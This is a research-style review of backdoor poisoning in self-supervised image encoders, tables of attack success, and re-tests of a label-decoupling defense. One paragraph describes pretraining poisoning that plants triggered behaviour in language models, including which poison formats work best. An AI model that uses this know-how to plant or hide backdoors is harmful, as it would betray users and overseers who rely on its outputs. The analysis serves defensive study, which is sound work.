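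In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) trained an MAE and a CAE (context autoencoder) on 20 ImageNet classes, then kept the encoders frozen while training a classifier on their outputs. The CAE hides half the patches and predicts codes that summarise the hidden content, rather than predicting the pixels. The attacker pasted either one 50×50 square or nine copies of it onto images of the target class, apparently poisoning 90% of that class, or 4.5% of the training set. The table shows the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

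| Encoder and trigger | CIFAR-10, clean encoder | CIFAR-10, poisoned encoder | STL-10, clean encoder | STL-10, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, one square | 50.2% | 53.0% | 15.1% | 28.9% |
| MAE, nine squares | 57.0% | 98.9% | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| CAE, one square | 28.3% | 26.6% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| CAE, nine squares | 34.5% | 52.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% |

A clean MAE already sent 57% of these CIFAR-10 images to the target class, so poisoning accounts for only part of the 98.9%. The STL-10 results are better evidence. Nine squares raised the rate by 80 percentage points, so an encoder can learn a working backdoor without matching views. But the nine squares cover about 45% of the image if they don't overlap, and the same attack barely affected the CAE on STL-10.

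Shen and colleagues think a single square fails because the mask can hide it. That can't fully explain the failure, because a random mask that hides 75% of the patches covers all 16 of the square's patches only about 1% of the time. Extra copies of the square may help more by making the trigger a larger part of what the network has to rebuild. Three copies were enough for a rate of 96.0% on CIFAR-10. The position of a single square hardly mattered.

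The pattern mattered a great deal, though. Nine copies of the square that Saha and colleagues used for laptops gave a rate of 62.7% on STL-10 but 0.0% on CIFAR-10, where the clean encoder's rate was 57.6%. Poisoning clearly changed the encoder's response to this trigger, but on CIFAR-10 it moved the images away from the target class. Nine plain white squares gave 7.2% on STL-10, less than the 13.4% with a clean encoder.

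Shen and colleagues also tested BadEncoder, an attack that tampers with an already trained encoder. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, even with the CAE. The attacker replaces the patch-rebuilding task with a loss that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of a chosen example, so the result doesn't show that rebuilding patches teaches an encoder to link a trigger with a class. When Shen and colleagues left the masking on during the tampering, success on STL-10 fell from 99.2% to zero.

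### Predicting features instead of pixels

Two important families of encoders remain largely untested. One is DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slow-moving average of itself on another crop of the same image. If Saha and colleagues' explanation is right, DINO should be vulnerable because it matches views.

The other family is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes it as one encoder that processes the visible part of an input, a second that processes the hidden part, and a predictor that estimates the second set of features from the first. The image version, I-JEPA, hides a few large blocks and needs no hand-designed augmentations, according to *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026). There seems to be no published test of DINO or JEPA encoders trained on images with a planted trigger, though one may exist.

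The closest evidence comes from videos that no attacker had poisoned. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained models on videos of a moving dot with background noise. When the noise stayed fixed throughout a video, the JEPA methods failed to track the dot, while a model that reconstructed the pixels tracked it except at the highest noise levels. All the methods tracked the dot when the noise changed in every frame. The JEPA methods likely failed on fixed noise because it is easy to predict, so the encoder can represent the noise and ignore the dot.

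As *H-JEPA* (2026) points out, the earlier theory behind this explanation showed that an encoder that copies the noise can reach zero loss, but not that training tends to produce such an encoder. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found a similar failure in two architectures that combine prediction with a contrastive loss. It addresses this by taking the negatives from the same recording, so that they share the noise and the encoder can't use it to tell them apart.

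Unlike this noise, a trigger is the same on every poisoned image and absent from most others. If the comparison still holds, I-JEPA should be more vulnerable to a pattern that covers the whole image than to a small patch, because the visible and hidden parts would both contain the pattern and the usual blur and colour changes would not weaken it.

### Clustering without a classifier

Contrastive clustering models group images without a trained classifier head. The main model that Zhou and colleagues attacked combines a loss much like SimCLR's with a second loss on the groups. The network gives each image a probability of belonging to each group. For every group, the second loss makes these probabilities agree between the two sets of views and differ from those for other groups. A patch that puts the same images together in both sets of views can therefore lower both losses.

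Zhou and colleagues gave each class its own patch and poisoned 10% of the images. When test images carried the wrong class's patch, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 10.4% on STL-10 and from 88.4% to 73.3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Normalised mutual information measures how closely groups match classes, regardless of which group goes with which class. On STL-10 it fell less sharply, from 68.5 to 43.6 out of 100. This suggests the patches moved many images of the same class into the same wrong group instead of scattering them.

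This is strong evidence that a model can learn a trigger and act on it without any labels in training. It doesn't show that an attacker can poison the data without labels, because Zhou and colleagues used the true classes to decide where each patch went.

Putting a patch on only one class had a weaker effect. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell from 89.3% to 80.5% when the patch appeared on images of other classes, so most of these images still went to the right group rather than the target class's group. The results also varied between models. With a patch for each class, accuracy on triggered images was 28.8% for one clustering model and 70.9% for another, although both had about 90% accuracy when trained and tested on clean images.

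### Watermarks as a test of reliability

The owner of a data set might want encoders to learn a trigger. Dai and colleagues tested whether a trigger could serve as a watermark, a hidden mark that shows whether an encoder was trained on the owner's images. The owner adds the trigger to some of the images and later queries the suspect encoder with new images from other classes. As in the earlier measure, $\Delta$ is the rise in the new images' average cosine similarity when the owner adds the trigger to them. A large $\Delta$ suggests that the encoder was trained on the marked data. A watermark is easier to achieve than a backdoor because the trigger only has to make images more similar to each other and need not move them to a chosen class.

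Even so, the simpler triggers were unreliable. The frequency trigger from the CTRL attack worked well on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, where $\Delta$ was 0.31 and attack success was 97.9%. With MoCo v2 on the same data, $\Delta$ was 0.007 and attack success was no better than chance. On ImageNet-100, $\Delta$ was close to zero for both this trigger and a simple patch with all four training methods, although the patch was tiny on these larger images.

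All four methods match views, but the attack failed on MoCo v2, so view matching alone doesn't guarantee that an encoder learns a repeated pattern. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly changing second encoder makes it less sensitive to the frequency trigger. But BYOL has a similar component, and the attack succeeded on it about 66% of the time. MoCo v2's standard augmentations include blur, which could explain the failure better if Dai and colleagues kept it.

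More elaborate attacks produced a clear signal on ImageNet-100, with a $\Delta$ of 0.14 to 0.60 for Noisy Alignment and 0.11 to 0.24 for the optimised trigger of Sun and colleagues. However, the optimised trigger also gave 0.03 to 0.12 in encoders trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, so part of its signal comes from the effect it has on any encoder. An owner who set the threshold too low could accuse somebody who had never used the data.

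### Captions and text

Image-text training also matches pairs, but each pair is an image and its caption. In the attack by Carlini and Terzis, the caption acts as a false label, because the loss pulls the features of a triggered picture directly towards the class that its caption mentions. This may be why the attack needed so few poisoned pictures. Dai and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they consider changing captions much like changing labels. There is also reason to interpret such attacks cautiously, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Assimilation Matters* that OpenAI's official CLIP model responds to some features as if they were backdoor triggers, although nobody had planted them.

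Language models also learn without human labels, by predicting the next piece of a text. But an attacker can write a trigger followed by the output it should cause, which makes the trigger directly useful for the prediction. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and data sets grow. How the attacker writes those documents can matter a lot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and tested a rare string, placed at random positions, as the trigger. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the attacker's output 16.2% of the time when the poisoned texts were declarations, but only 0.2% when they were demonstrations. Without poisoning, the rate was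 zero.

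## Whether a learned trigger becomes a backdoor once labels are used

Saha and colleagues trained the classifier head on clean labels, so their attack success reflects the features the encoder had learned. Huang and colleagues included the false labels, so their head could learn to associate any trace of the trigger in the features with the target label, even if the encoder still grouped the triggered image with its true class.

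### A head with one trigger direction

Suppose an encoder describes each image with just two numbers. One of them, $u$, is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks. The other, $v$, is 1 if the image contains the trigger square and 0 if it doesn't. A linear head combines them with weights $a$ and $b$, and answers "cat" if the score is positive:

$$s = au + bv$$

If the head trains on clean images, $v$ is always 0, so the weight $b$ has no effect on the loss and stays at its starting value. Suppose that value is 0 and $a$ grows to 4. A truck with the square then scores −4, so the head classifies it as a truck.

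If the labeled data also includes trucks that carry the square and the false label "cat", the head has to raise $b$ above 4 to fit them without misclassifying clean trucks. If $b$ reaches 8, a truck with the square scores 4 and is classified as a cat, while a clean truck still scores −4. Attack success rises from 0% to 100% without any change to the encoder.

With a clean head, the attack works only if the square changes $u$. If the encoder maps a triggered truck to $u = 0.5$, the clean head gives it a score of 2 and classifies the truck as a cat.

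False labels make the head a sensitive but imperfect test. If the square changes $v$ by only 0.1, $b$ has to exceed 40, and a head trained for a few epochs may not reach that value. The test is much less sensitive to clean-label poisoning, where the images with the square really are cats and already score 4 without $b$. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each of these images initially produces a gradient on $b$ about 55 times smaller than a falsely labelled truck does.

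### The frozen-encoder test

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing the encoder separately in an ablation study, where they removed or replaced parts of the defense. They used CIFAR-10 and the poisoning rates from their main experiments (2.5% for the label-consistent attack and 5% for the others). The table shows attack success.

| Training | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
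| No defense | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Encoder trained with labels, rest of the defense unchanged | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Frozen SimCLR encoder, head trained on all given labels with cross-entropy | 5.2% | 12.2% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| The same, with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.1% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| The same, then the head fine-tuned on the trusted half | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
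| Full defense | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The version with a supervised encoder also included data filtering and fine-tuning, so it isn't exactly comparable to the frozen-encoder tests, but the gap is far too large for those extra steps to explain.

The heads trained with cross-entropy on the frozen SimCLR encoder classified 80% to 82% of clean images correctly. If the trigger had no effect and their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would classify about 2% of images from other classes as cats. All four attack success rates are well above 2%.

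Mistakes are rarely spread evenly across classes, though. Dogs are easy to mistake for cats, and if "cat" received twice its share of the mistakes, the expected rate would be about 4%. In the three dirty-label attacks, the false labels also make "cat" the most common label in the training set. The trigger may therefore contribute nothing to the rates for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. The best comparison would be the share of clean images from other classes that the same heads classify as cats, but Huang and colleagues do not report it.

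The Blended rate of 12.2% is harder to dismiss. The faint picture might simply make images harder to recognise, or it might look slightly like a cat to any encoder, since it shows Hello Kitty. The change of loss function helps to test these explanations. Symmetric cross-entropy gives less weight to ordinary cross-entropy and adds a second term, which Zhao and Wressnegger simplify to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C(1-p)$$

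Here $p$ is the probability that the head gives to the image's label, and $C$ is a constant. At the usual settings, a label with a probability of 1% produces a gradient on the head about a fifth as large as under ordinary cross-entropy. Training can therefore leave the head largely unaffected by a false label that conflicts with the features.

With this loss, Blended's success rate halved, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. If the picture only made images harder to recognise or more like cats, the new loss should have made little difference. So about half of the original rate probably came from the head linking false labels to a trace of the trigger.

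Even for Blended, the trace must have been weak, because the head had 2,500 false labels to learn from and a strong trigger direction would have taken attack success close to 100%. This supports the view of Huang and colleagues better than the results of their full defense do, because the head could learn the trigger from images that nobody had yet filtered. The evidence is weaker for the label-consistent attack, whose correct labels made the head much less likely to learn to use the square.

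Fine-tuning the head on the trusted half of the data lowered the rates further. Hardly any of those images were poisoned, but the head started with weights learned from the false labels, so this test differed slightly from the one Saha and colleagues used.

### Other ways to attach labels

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, put a 5×5 BadNets patch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained SimCLR for 1,000 epochs. They grouped the labelled images, a fifth of the data set, into ten clusters by their features and replaced each image's label with the most common one in its cluster. After several rounds of training on labels that started from these clusters, attack success was 0.92%, compared with 100% for a classifier trained on the original labels. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.7% to 72.0%.

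A vote within each cluster can't isolate a trigger direction as a linear head can. It gives triggered images the target label only if images with that label dominate their cluster. About 1,000 of the 10,000 labelled images were poisoned, enough to fill an average cluster, so the result is evidence against triggered images forming their own cluster. It provides little evidence about weaker traces of the trigger in the features, and Pal and colleagues tried this method on only one attack.

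A backdoor in the same model can work with one kind of classifier and fail with another. In Carlini and Terzis's image-text experiments, the attack sometimes worked when the model chose a class from text descriptions, but not when it used a linear head. They leave the reason open. One possibility is that the attacker's captions tie the trigger to the text for the target class, while nothing in clean images trains a linear head to give the trigger any weight.

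### Re-tests of the defense

Other re-tests cover the complete defense, so their results also depend on the filtering and fine-tuning. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which proposes a rival defense, largely confirms the original results on CIFAR-10. It reports attack success of 1.25% for BadNets, 1.96% for Blended, 0.95% for WaNet, 1.87% for the label-consistent attack, 1.42% for the Filter attack, and 1.51% for SIG, which adds stripes to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

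BackdoorBench, a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, gave much worse results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with "airplane" as the target class and a variant of ResNet-18. Wu also helped design the defense, so the test was not fully independent, but he had no obvious reason to make the defense look bad. The two attacks new here are the low-frequency attack, which adds a smooth pattern, and SSBA, which hides a short string in each image as a pattern that varies slightly from image to image.

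| Attack | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Accuracy, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1% | 87.7% | 1.3% | 89.7% |
| Blended | 99.99% | 75.0% | 99.98% | 69.9% |
| WaNet | 9.9% | 72.2% | 6.6% | 80.9% |
| Input-aware | 6.1% | 76.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% |
| Label-consistent | 5.8% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| SIG | 95.6% | 74.9% | 100% | 60.7% |
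| Low-frequency | 15.7% | 84.0% | 99.7% | 51.0% |
| SSBA | 11.3% | 72.2% | 99.5% | 63.5% |

Some of the lower rates may partly reflect poor accuracy. With 72% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes, about 3% of images from other classes would be classified as the target class even without a backdoor. The 0% for the label-consistent attack is also less impressive than it looks, because at a poisoning rate of 10% every airplane in the training set is poisoned, and the classifier may have stopped predicting that class.

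More recently, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and re-tested 16 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, but they did not include the decoupling defense. They found that most studies test defenses only against dirty-label attacks, which discarding labels should hinder most.

### Where the failures arise

Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor even if the encoder has ignored the trigger, because a network learns the link between a trigger and a label very quickly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, 2026) trained an ordinary network alongside a two-layer shortcut from the image to the classifier. Under all five attacks they tried, the shortcut had higher attack success but lower accuracy than the main network early in training. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that trusting too large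 a share of the data can recreate the backdoor during fine-tuning.

The harm done by false labels that survive a filter probably also depends on what happens to the poisoned images the filter catches. The few poisoned images that got through Wang and colleagues' filter were enough to plant a backdoor. A similarly small number did little harm in Huang and colleagues' defense, probably because it kept the other poisoned images without labels. If the network then predicts the true classes of those images, the trigger appears with labels like "truck" and "frog" far more often than with the false label "cat". Wang and colleagues had discarded the images their filter caught, and when they relabelled them instead, the attack's success rate also fell sharply.

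One failure clearly comes from fine-tuning. With a VGG-19 network, the defense reached only 10% accuracy, the same as a classifier that gives every image the same label, and attack success was either 0% or 100%. Wu and colleagues traced the instability to the semi-supervised stage and found that the defense was stable when the network had batch normalisation layers.

The later stages are also the more likely cause of the BadNets failures on other networks, because a label-free encoder is unlikely to learn a 3×3 corner patch spread over many classes. With the defense in place and 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time on DenseNet-161, 86.8% on MobileNetV3-Large and 94.3% on EfficientNet-B3. The rate for EfficientNet-B3 was only 9.5% without any defense, so the defense made the backdoor much stronger. The three defended networks were also only 54% to 67% accurate.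 If their features were poor, many clean images would have had high losses too, making it harder for the filter to separate them from poisoned ones.

Success rates for the low-frequency and SSBA attacks rose from below 16% to nearly 100% when the poisoning rate doubled. That jump fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, that errors compounded during repeated filtering, better than it fits a gradual change in the encoder. Accuracy on clean images also fell to 51% and 64%, far below the roughly 82% that a simple head on frozen features reached in the ablation study. Fine-tuning should have raised accuracy, so something probably went wrong at that stage, unless the encoder was already much worse.

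The encoder may be partly why the Blended attack succeeded at both poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues mixed in the picture at twice the strength that Huang and colleagues had used. Even the weaker picture had left a trace in the frozen features, so the stronger one may have left enough for the head to use. Without results for each stage, we can't tell how much of the attack's success this explains.

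Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the head was trained on false labels. The ablation study doesn't support this for the four attacks it covers, but it leaves out the input-aware attack, so their explanation could still be right for that one.

Zhao and Wressnegger's analysis suggests that the filter accounts for the defense's results. They found that the added term $C(1-p)$ clearly separated poisoned images from clean ones, while ordinary cross-entropy separated them less clearly. If triggered images had merged with the target class, the head would have fitted their false labels easily, and neither loss should have separated them well.

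SIG is the trigger most likely to have been learned by the encoder itself. Its stripes appear only on target-class images and cover the whole image. They repeat about every five pixels, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel would leave about half their strength.

However, fine-tuning could explain this failure equally well. Training on the striped airplanes that pass the filter is an ordinary clean-label attack, which succeeded 97% of the time at the 5% poisoning rate when no defense was used. Freezing Wu and colleagues' encoder and training a head on clean labels would show whether the encoder had already linked the stripes to airplanes.
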